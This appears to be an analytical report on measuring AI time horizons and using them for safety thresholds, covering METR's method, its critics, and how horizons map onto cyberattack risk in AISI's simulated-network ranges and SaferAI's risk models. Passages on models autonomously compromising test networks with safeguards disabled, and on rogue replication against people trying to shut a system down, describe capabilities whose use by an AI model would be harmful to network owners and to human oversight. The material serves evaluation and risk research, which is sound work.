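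That new suite, TH2, solves part of the problem. It includes much longer tasks, some of which the strongest models fail, so a horizon of 40 hours now rests on results near that length rather than on extrapolation. But most of its human times are estimates, which are the least accurate kind. If the estimators tend to judge long tasks to be twice their true length, the horizons of the best models will also come out about twice too long, and adding more tasks with the same error will not reveal it. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their TH2 report that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

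TH2 will also run out. With horizons growing tenfold in a year, a suite with tasks ten times as long as the old ones stays useful for only about one year longer, and timing people on those tasks would take up a good part of that year.

There may also be a deeper limit on how long the tasks in a suite can be. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, while a month-long project is fairly easy to divide and may even go better for it. Most projects that take years consist of smaller jobs. METR has a rule against counting separable jobs as one task, so it may have trouble finding enough tasks that are truly a month long. And if agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might be able to take on projects of almost any size by splitting them up and keeping good records. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project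 cleanly could itself take two months of work. If it works even partly, the difference between a two-week horizon and a six-month one will mean much less than one would expect from the numbers. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need.

### What this does to a threshold

Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above 20 hours. Did Opus 4.6 cross the line?

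The 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies roughly a 46% chance that the model's horizon is above 20 hours, assuming the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed. The centre of that distribution corresponds to √(5.3 × 66), or 18.7 hours, and its standard deviation is ln(66/5.3)/3.92, or about 0.64. The 20-hour line is therefore about a tenth of a standard deviation above the centre.

METR's estimate of 12 hours is well below that centre because the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Centring the bell curve on 12 hours and keeping its width the same lowers the chance to about 21%.

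| Threshold | Chance that Opus 4.6 is above it, curve centred on 18.7 hours | Same, curve centred on 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 91% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 33% |
| 20 hours | 46% | 21% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 3% |

The first version uses the upper end of the interval as stated, and the second gives more weight to the best estimate. Neither accounts for the errors that the interval leaves out. A court or regulator would have to choose between them, and at 20 hours that choice alone changes the probability by more than a factor of two.

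The method works much better in the middle of a suite's range. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 2.0 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.4 hours. A threshold of 3 hours 20 minutes is proportionally as far above that estimate as 20 hours is above 12, and the same calculation gives a chance of about 3% that o3's horizon exceeds it. The 20-hour threshold was a bad fit for the suite mainly because it was above the suite's ceiling.

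A cautious regulator might act on the upper end of the interval and treat a model as above the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise. This makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm. It would also give developers a reason to pay for longer tasks, since better measurement would be the quickest way to show that a model is below the threshold.

But the upper end depends on the suite at least as much as on the model. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of under five hours and an upper end of 20 hours 25 minutes, so it would have crossed the 20-hour line. On Time Horizon 1.1, the same model's upper end was 12.2 hours, well below the line. Near a suite's ceiling, a rule based on the upper end would flag every strong new model. That may be acceptable for a screening trigger, but it's a poor reason to hold back a product.

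Another option is to keep the best estimate but lower the trigger. If estimates are off by a factor of two at most, a ten-hour trigger will catch any model whose true horizon is above 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the range was 5.5 times the estimate. Allowing for that much error would lower the trigger for a 20-hour threshold to about 3.6 hours, the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months before Opus 4.6.

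It would be more honest to add a third result, "unmeasured", for any model whose interval extends past the suite ceiling. The developer would then have to use harder tests, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers could still use the horizon to clear weaker models with little effort, without claiming that it measures the strongest ones.

### Trends and rankings

METR argues in its note on the limits of the method that the data support the estimated growth rate much better than the estimate of any one model's horizon. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, and the doubling time hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

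Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the uncertainty about which of two models is better is smaller than their separate intervals suggest. METR still sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, but a twofold difference is more informative. A developer could require a full set of domain tests whenever a model's horizon is at least twice that of the last model it tested fully, with both measured on the same suite. Opus 4.6 would have met this condition, at 12 hours against about five for Opus 4.5, without anyone having to settle its true horizon. The rule would still fail above the suite's ceiling, where even the order of the models becomes doubtful.

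The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12.5 times the lower end. That is about 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. An evaluator who can't tell whether a particular model has crossed 20 hours can still be fairly confident that some model will cross it within about a year.

Forecasts further ahead are much weaker. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Even the recent past is less certain than it looks. METR's note cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The note also gives an example of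 how much the assumed growth can affect a forecast, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that predicts the pace of AI development. Changing only the number that sets how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

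## How well a horizon carries over to other kinds of task

A horizon measured on software tasks can help with judging biological or cyber risk only if it is informative about other kinds of work. In that work, tasks that take people longer must also be harder for AI systems, and the horizon must be close to the software horizon or differ from it by a known factor.

Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon only when the success curve keeps falling as tasks take humans longer, so that it crosses 50% just once. If the curve is nearly flat, it may never reach 50%, or a tiny change in the data may move the crossing by a factor of ten.

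There is a plausible reason why agents fail more often on longer software tasks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a chain of 34 dependent steps about half the time, and a chain of 68 about a quarter of the time. If a longer task doesn't contain more dependent steps, there is less reason to expect it to be harder.

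### Where human time predicts success

In July 2025, METR applied its method to nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people take and find published scores for many leading models, and it ran almost no new experiments.

Where the scores were detailed enough, METR fitted the slope *b* of each model's success curve. If the slope is below a cut-off of 0.25, METR considers the relationship between task length and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. At the cut-off, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by 28%, compared with 82% at the average slope of about 0.6 on METR's own software suite.

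Success rates fell even more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's suite. Video length was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, when the best software horizons were around 100 minutes.

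METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained this. It ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, a drop METR could not distinguish from zero. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. Video length is also a poor measure of human time because viewers can skip through a video. This result is therefore mostly evidence against using the length of the material as a substitute for timing people.

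Price also turned out to be a poor substitute for measured human time, so an evaluator who can't afford to time people can't safely use it instead. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance software jobs, each with the price a client offered. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs had no significant relationship with price, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder for AI, especially as the work is close to what METR tests. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the main researchers behind METR's original study wrote that the reason was still unknown.

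The relationship between human time and model success can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's success well but was only weakly related to that of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though METR warns that the sample is small. Of the nine benchmarks, this one is the closest to the scientific knowledge behind concerns about biological risk, and the horizon on it became hard to measure for the more capable models, which matter most for that risk.

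### How much horizons differ

METR found the following for leading models in mid-2025:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | Mostly timed professionals |
| Mathematics contest (mock AIME) | Within a range of roughly 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months | Estimates of how candidates should divide three hours among 15 questions |
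| Using a computer by sight (OSWorld) | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning | Similar to software | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months | None; METR used the driving system's failure rate |

Horizons therefore grew rapidly on other task suites as well as METR's own, but benchmarks with equal growth can still have horizons of different lengths. The tasks in OSWorld are simple for people, who succeed about 73% of the time and take a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time when Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* was written. One reason may be poor mouse control, to which the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on a benchmark where agents can read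 the underlying structure of a web page.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, or about two years of growth at the software rate. If the gap stayed constant, a regulator could correct for it by treating computer use as two years behind software. A fixed correction won't always work, because horizons for some tasks, such as driving, grow at a different rate. In two years, a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while a driving horizon that doubles every 20 months only a little more than doubles.

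These comparisons are rough because the human times come from such different people. Thomas Kwa, one of the two researchers who did the study, timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. For another software benchmark, the times are estimates for engineers who already know the code, whereas METR's contractors start without that knowledge. Maintainers were so much faster than contractors on METR's own code that the choice of reference group alone could explain a tenfold gap between two benchmarks, though probably not a hundredfold one. For OSWorld, METR also lacked the detailed scores needed to fit a slope, so it assumed the same 0.6 as for software.

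The biggest gap in the evidence is in dangerous domains. METR listed CVE-Bench, which tests the exploitation of software flaws, and ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory procedures, among the benchmarks that still lacked data on how long the tasks take humans. Researchers have since measured horizons for cyberattacks, but the 2025 study contains no evidence about whether a software horizon predicts skill in a laboratory.

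### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept only those for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They then collected 12,078 examples of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work reported how long each example would take and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

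The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and their success depended little on how long a task takes humans. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of success by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, a tenfold increase lowered the logit by 1.08.

A drop of 0.27 for every tenfold increase is a slope *b* of about 0.08, a third of METR's cut-off. None of the 22 groups of occupations would pass METR's test. The steepest slope, for personal care and service, is about 0.12, and the slope for computer and mathematical jobs is 0.09. In 11 of the groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. For some of these, such as legal work, they had too few ratings to be sure, but they had 5,235 for healthcare practitioners and the curve was still almost flat.

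A horizon is close to useless on such a flat curve. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. This solid but modest improvement multiplied the 60% horizon by 43, from an hour and a half to about 65 hours. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, the same improvement would multiply it by 2.6. Meanwhile, the 80% horizon on the work tasks never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate at a given task length.

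Mertens and colleagues rule out several explanations for why the curve is so flat compared with METR's. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the reported times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically a factor of 5.5. Fitting each model separately didn't generally give steeper curves either. Mertens and colleagues think the more likely cause is that METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while ordinary work often doesn't.

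The format may matter at least as much. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or asking questions. A person might spend a week on the real task, but the model only had to write a page about it, which takes roughly the same number of steps whatever the subject. The flat curve may therefore be partly a product of the survey, and an agent that had to carry out the week's work might have a steeper one. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this kind of work.

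These results suggest that a time horizon is the wrong measure for a model that only gives written advice. They don't refute METR's findings for agents that carry out long projects.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR's tasks are also limited to software work that a program can score. Any such task can also serve as a training exercise for reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to train their models. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. METR acknowledges in its note that, to avoid any overestimate of real performance, test tasks would have to be more realistic than the companies' own exercises, which is hard to achieve.

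This could make the trend too steep as well as the horizons too long. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR also mostly builds tasks that current models fail but later ones might manage in one or two years. That is sensible for a test that has to last, but it favours the kinds of work where progress is about to happen.

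Real work is usually messier than the tasks used to measure time horizons. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks that take a minute or more on 16 aspects of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working and whether a single mistake does lasting damage. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Even those are fairly tidy, because no task in the original suite involves another autonomous agent, and a single mistake does lasting damage in very few of them.

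METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised or documented that nobody would want to use it. These flaws matter less to a criminal who needs a program to work once than to a company that has to maintain it for years.

Data from inside OpenAI give some idea of how much agents' success can vary across one company's technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

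If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is probably a little under three hours. The best models reach about 40 hours on METR's newest suite, some 15 times as long. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so if OpenAI counts the hours of researchers who know its systems well, familiarity alone could account for the gap. In that case, the agents may not be much worse at real work than at METR's tasks.

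Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger discrepancy at the 80% level. Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam derived those estimates from a composite index of benchmark scores, not from METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If one in five tasks that staff hand over is impossible, no agent can succeed on more than 80% of them. Naam's broader point is still reasonable, since tests that a machine can score do favour clearly defined work.

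If a measured horizon overstates the length of the messy, real-world tasks a model can complete, a safety threshold based on it will cause false alarms rather than missed dangers, provided that the dangerous work is messy too.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks without a clear right answer, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

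Models with a horizon of about a working week on software produced nothing useful in a job that METR's staff do all the time. This makes a long horizon weaker evidence that AI can take over research, which depends on deciding what is worth testing. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such decisions because nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

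A result of zero is hard to turn into a warning because it gives no curve to fit and doesn't show how close the next model will be to success. A company could also speed up its research a great deal with agents that lack judgement, as long as its own researchers choose the questions.

### The case against METR's graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's results, partly on grounds of realism. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But converting a success rate into a horizon also requires knowing how long those tasks are.

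Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's suite, have public solutions. Of the 35 groups of related METR tasks that Witkin traced, 11 had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. METR later recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, and most models' horizons changed only slightly. This partly answers the objection, but the recalculation still includes any private tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

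The most serious objections concern the measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR found the engineers it timed mostly through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that about three of them completed each task. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more, and only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed. METR's own review of 50 recordings found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

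METR gave Witkin no comment before publication. In its January 2026 note, METR defends the growth rate rather than the exact hours, and a uniform error in the human times would not change that rate.

Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. An expert may be only slightly faster than METR's engineers at finding a file but many times faster at a long job in a familiar program. Correcting for this would shorten the time estimates for long tasks more than for short ones and slow the apparent growth. The objection is sound, but its effect is limited. METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks were ten times too high relative to the shortest, about ten doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine, which is still very fast.

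The small number of tasks is a separate weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. METR has since added longer tasks.

A reader of Witkin's article suggested that critics should predict how far the results will carry over and then test their predictions. Some commentators had expected no exponential growth outside software, and METR's cross-domain study is evidence against that view. Witkin's conclusion goes too far as an objection to using horizons to measure how fast AI is improving. It is a much stronger objection to a legal threshold of, say, 20 hours, because such a rule depends on the number of hours being right.

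### Which harmful work resembles the measured tasks

Finding flaws in a program on one's own computer is very close to what METR measures. The attacker can try as often as necessary, an automatic test can check whether the attack works, and nobody interferes. The engineering part of AI research is similar, because researchers can quickly test whether new code runs faster or a training method gives better results. For work like this, a software horizon is reasonable evidence of ability.

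A failed attempt to break into a live, defended network may alert the defenders, who then change the system and lock the attacker out. Rogue replication would also meet resistance, since an AI system would have to obtain money and computers while people tried to shut it down. METR's tasks mostly lack these difficulties, so its horizons probably overstate how well agents would do at either activity. A 50% success rate is also less impressive where one mistake can end the whole attempt.

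There is hardly any evidence on whether a software horizon carries over to deceiving people. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that its suite then had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human, and Mertens and colleagues left such exchanges out too. The time a human takes may also be a bad measure of difficulty for this kind of work. A fraud can take weeks mainly because the victim is slow to reply, and an AI system can carry on thousands of conversations at once. A model with a short software horizon could therefore be very effective at fraud.

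Physical work is the kind of task furthest from METR's suite. According to METR's note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. Robots have improved since. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's model learned to make a four-legged robot with an arm step on a bin's pedal and throw away drink cans, after practising in a simulation that the model built itself. Rao doesn't report how long this takes a person, so the result can't be placed on METR's scale.

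## Turning the steps of an attack into expert hours

An eight-hour horizon is weak evidence of danger unless we know how many hours of skilled work a harmful project takes. A threat model already lists the steps of such a project, but usually not how long each one takes.

Analysts would ask experts how long each step of the attack would take a skilled person who doesn't know the target, since METR measures its tasks by how long they take people like this. They would then identify the steps that hold attackers back and compare the hours for those steps with a model's time horizon on similar work. Steps that attackers can already do matter much less, however long they take.

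Suppose an attack takes 60 hours, of which 50 are routine for any criminal group and 10 need a rare specialist. In the simple case from earlier, the odds of success are the horizon divided by the task length. A model with a 10-hour horizon then has about a one in seven chance of carrying out the whole attack alone. But it has an even chance of doing the specialist's part, which may be the only part the group can't do itself.

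### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

Researchers have tried this mostly in cybersecurity, partly because the field already has standard descriptions of how attacks proceed. One of these, the Cyberattack Chain, has seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final aim.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require a lot of time, effort or knowledge. They used timelines of real break-ins and asked experts to estimate how demanding each phase of past attacks was relative to the others. Then they picked 50 unpublished hacking challenges that test the skills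 needed at these bottlenecks.

Rodriguez and colleagues worry mainly that AI will make the demanding stages of an attack easy. Finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, which keeps some attacks out of reach for all but well-funded groups. They therefore propose measuring how much a model reduces the resources needed at each bottleneck, for instance by comparing its completion time with a person's. Relative estimates are enough to find a bottleneck, but comparing it with a time horizon requires an absolute estimate in hours.

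Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now far out of date, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time on avoiding detection and similar skills but only about 6% of the time on exploiting flaws. Although the scores themselves no longer matter, the gap between them does, because a single time horizon for hacking would average over the two skills, while a real attack can fail at whichever step the model does worst.

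### Horizons for hacking tasks

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies METR's method to AISI's own set of hacking tasks. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and allows the model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

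In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats as an upper bound. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model moves this estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because the two models could already solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

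Without that limit, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but an attacker has no reason to keep to it. For a threat model, the relevant horizon is the one an AI model reaches on that attacker's budget.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Raising the budget to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The study also found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

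The Lyptus and AISI results are closer than they look. AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon, and on software tasks METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If that ratio applies to hacking, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly 65 to 95 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out about four months later, almost one doubling on AISI's trend, so its expected 50% horizon is two to three hours, close to what Lyptus measured.

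The doubling times differ partly because Lyptus starts at the beginning of 2024 and includes months before reasoning models existed. The studies also differ in their tasks, their models and the people who supplied the human times. A doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about six in a year, and one of 5.7 months by a little over four. Both studies have so few long tasks that this isn't a serious disagreement.

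An earlier version of the Lyptus work better shows how much the measured horizon depends on method. In June 2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Reaching three hours by February 2026 would take almost five doublings in eight months, but on trend there would be only one or two. Much of the rise must therefore come from changes in measurement. Peters had given each model one attempt per task and had relied heavily on AI help to estimate the human times. All of the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. A regulator who had used the June figures to set a cyber threshold in hours would have had to revise it the next year.

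Software and cyber horizons have grown at similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. But the two horizons may differ in length. METR estimated Opus 4.6's software horizon at about 12 hours, four times the Lyptus figure for hacking, although the small token budget in the Lyptus tests probably explains part of the gap.

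### Whole attacks in simulated networks

A model can be good at every skill an attack requires and still lose track of the attack halfway through. To test for this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over by chaining many steps together.

The best-known range is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that its 32-step attack would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The later Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*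 describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The Last Ones has an estimate in human hours, so it allows a rough check on whether a horizon predicts success in a whole attack. With the simple formula, METR's software horizon of 12 hours gives Opus 4.6 a 38% chance on a 20-hour task, and the Lyptus cyber horizon of about three hours gives 13%. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten attempts. The cyber horizon's lower prediction was closer to this result, even though AISI allowed far more tokens on the range, up to 100 million per attempt. Ten attempts at a single task are weak evidence, however.

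Long attacks may also separate models that look alike on short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with models that only their developers can run. On single hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked the skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The expert hours for a single step are relevant to the first kind of failure, and the hours for the whole attack are relevant to the second.

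The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but not into this one. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet that model had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

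Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Those hours are the agents' running times, so they can't serve as horizons. Neither can the five months AISI needed to build and secure the range, because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, building a test and passing it are different jobs. To put Zero Energy on a scale of human hours, AISI would need an estimate of how long experts take to break in. AISI acknowledges that it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

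The test also differed from a real attack in ways that mostly helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber. AISI didn't need an estimate in hours to reach this conclusion, because the models had carried out the kind of attack that OpenAI's definition of Critical describes.

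### One 20-hour task or five four-hour steps

Even with good estimates of the hours, the result depends on how the analyst divides them. For example, a model might have an eight-hour horizon and the attack might take an expert 20 hours, assuming the same simple odds as before.

| How the 20 hours are treated | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One 20-hour task | Not applicable | 29% |
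| Five 4-hour steps, one attempt each | 67% | 13% |
| Five 4-hour steps, each with one independent retry | 89% | 55% |
| Five 4-hour steps, each with one retry that usually fails the same way | 72% | 20% |

The odds of completing a four-hour step are 8/4, or 2 to 1, so the model succeeds two-thirds of the time. The probability of completing five in a row is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. This is less than half the 29% for a single 20-hour task, although the work and the model are the same.

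The mismatch comes from the logistic curve, which METR chose because it fits the results for whole tasks. Under that curve, the chances of completing the parts need not multiply to the chance of completing the whole. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) considers an alternative in which success falls exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had the same risk of a fatal error in every hour of work. The chance of success is then 2^(−*t*/*H*), which is 18% for the 20-hour attack however it is divided. On a set of mathematics problems, the two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. Analysts may therefore be unable to tell from ordinary benchmark results which curve to use.

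The 29% fits better if the attack resembles a 20-hour task in METR's suite, which already contains many dependent steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that METR's horizon counts the agent's own recovery from mistakes during a run. The 13% fits better if the steps are separate jobs and failing any one of them ends the attempt.

In the table, a retry means starting a step again from scratch after the model has failed to recover by itself. If the two attempts are independent, both fail one time in nine. Each step then succeeds 89% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 55% of the time.

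In practice, attempts are not independent, because whatever made a model fail, such as not knowing about a certain kind of flaw, is often still there the next time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Suppose its chance on the rest was one half. A task it had just failed would then be twice as likely to be one it always failed as one it sometimes solved, so a second attempt would work only one time in six. If retries work that rarely, each step succeeds 72% of the time and the whole attack 20% of the time, so most of the apparent benefit of retrying disappears.

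Correlation between steps raises the chance of completing the attack. If the five steps depend on the same skill, a model that can do one can probably do the others, so the chance is above 13%. If a single ability decides every step, the chance is 67%, the same as for one step. Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which this happened in models that answer without reasoning first, while the accuracy of the model Qwen3 held up fairly well over 100 turns when it was allowed to reason.

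A low chance of success per attack is not very reassuring if the attacker has many targets. Peters mentions a state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025 that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. At 13% each, an attacker could expect about four successes from 30 targets. If one success could do serious harm, a threshold set at the full length of the attack would be much too high.

### Risk models with a probability for each step

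Of the groups discussed here, SaferAI, a French research organisation, has gone furthest in turning test results into estimates of harm. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by combining the number of attackers, how often each one attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success.

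To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. They keep the tactics essential to the attack and assume that all of them must succeed. A tactic may include several techniques, and the attacker may need all of them or only one. If two alternative techniques each work two-thirds of the time and are independent, at least one works 89% of the time, the same as for one technique with an independent retry. Independence is more believable for alternatives than for retries, because two different methods are less likely to fail for the same reason.

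Attackers often use one tactic several times, and whatever worked the first time will probably work again. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic, instead of multiplying separate probabilities for each use. The experts account for the correlation between uses when they make that estimate.

Murray and colleagues use historical data on attacks to set a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then see a benchmark task and estimate how each quantity in the baseline would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. This is close to the human time used to calculate a time horizon, but it is a team's record rather than one professional's typical time. BountyBench uses 40 real software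 flaws and has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the lists.

Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts gave the estimates for the other eight. Their probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but they predicted less additional risk overall.

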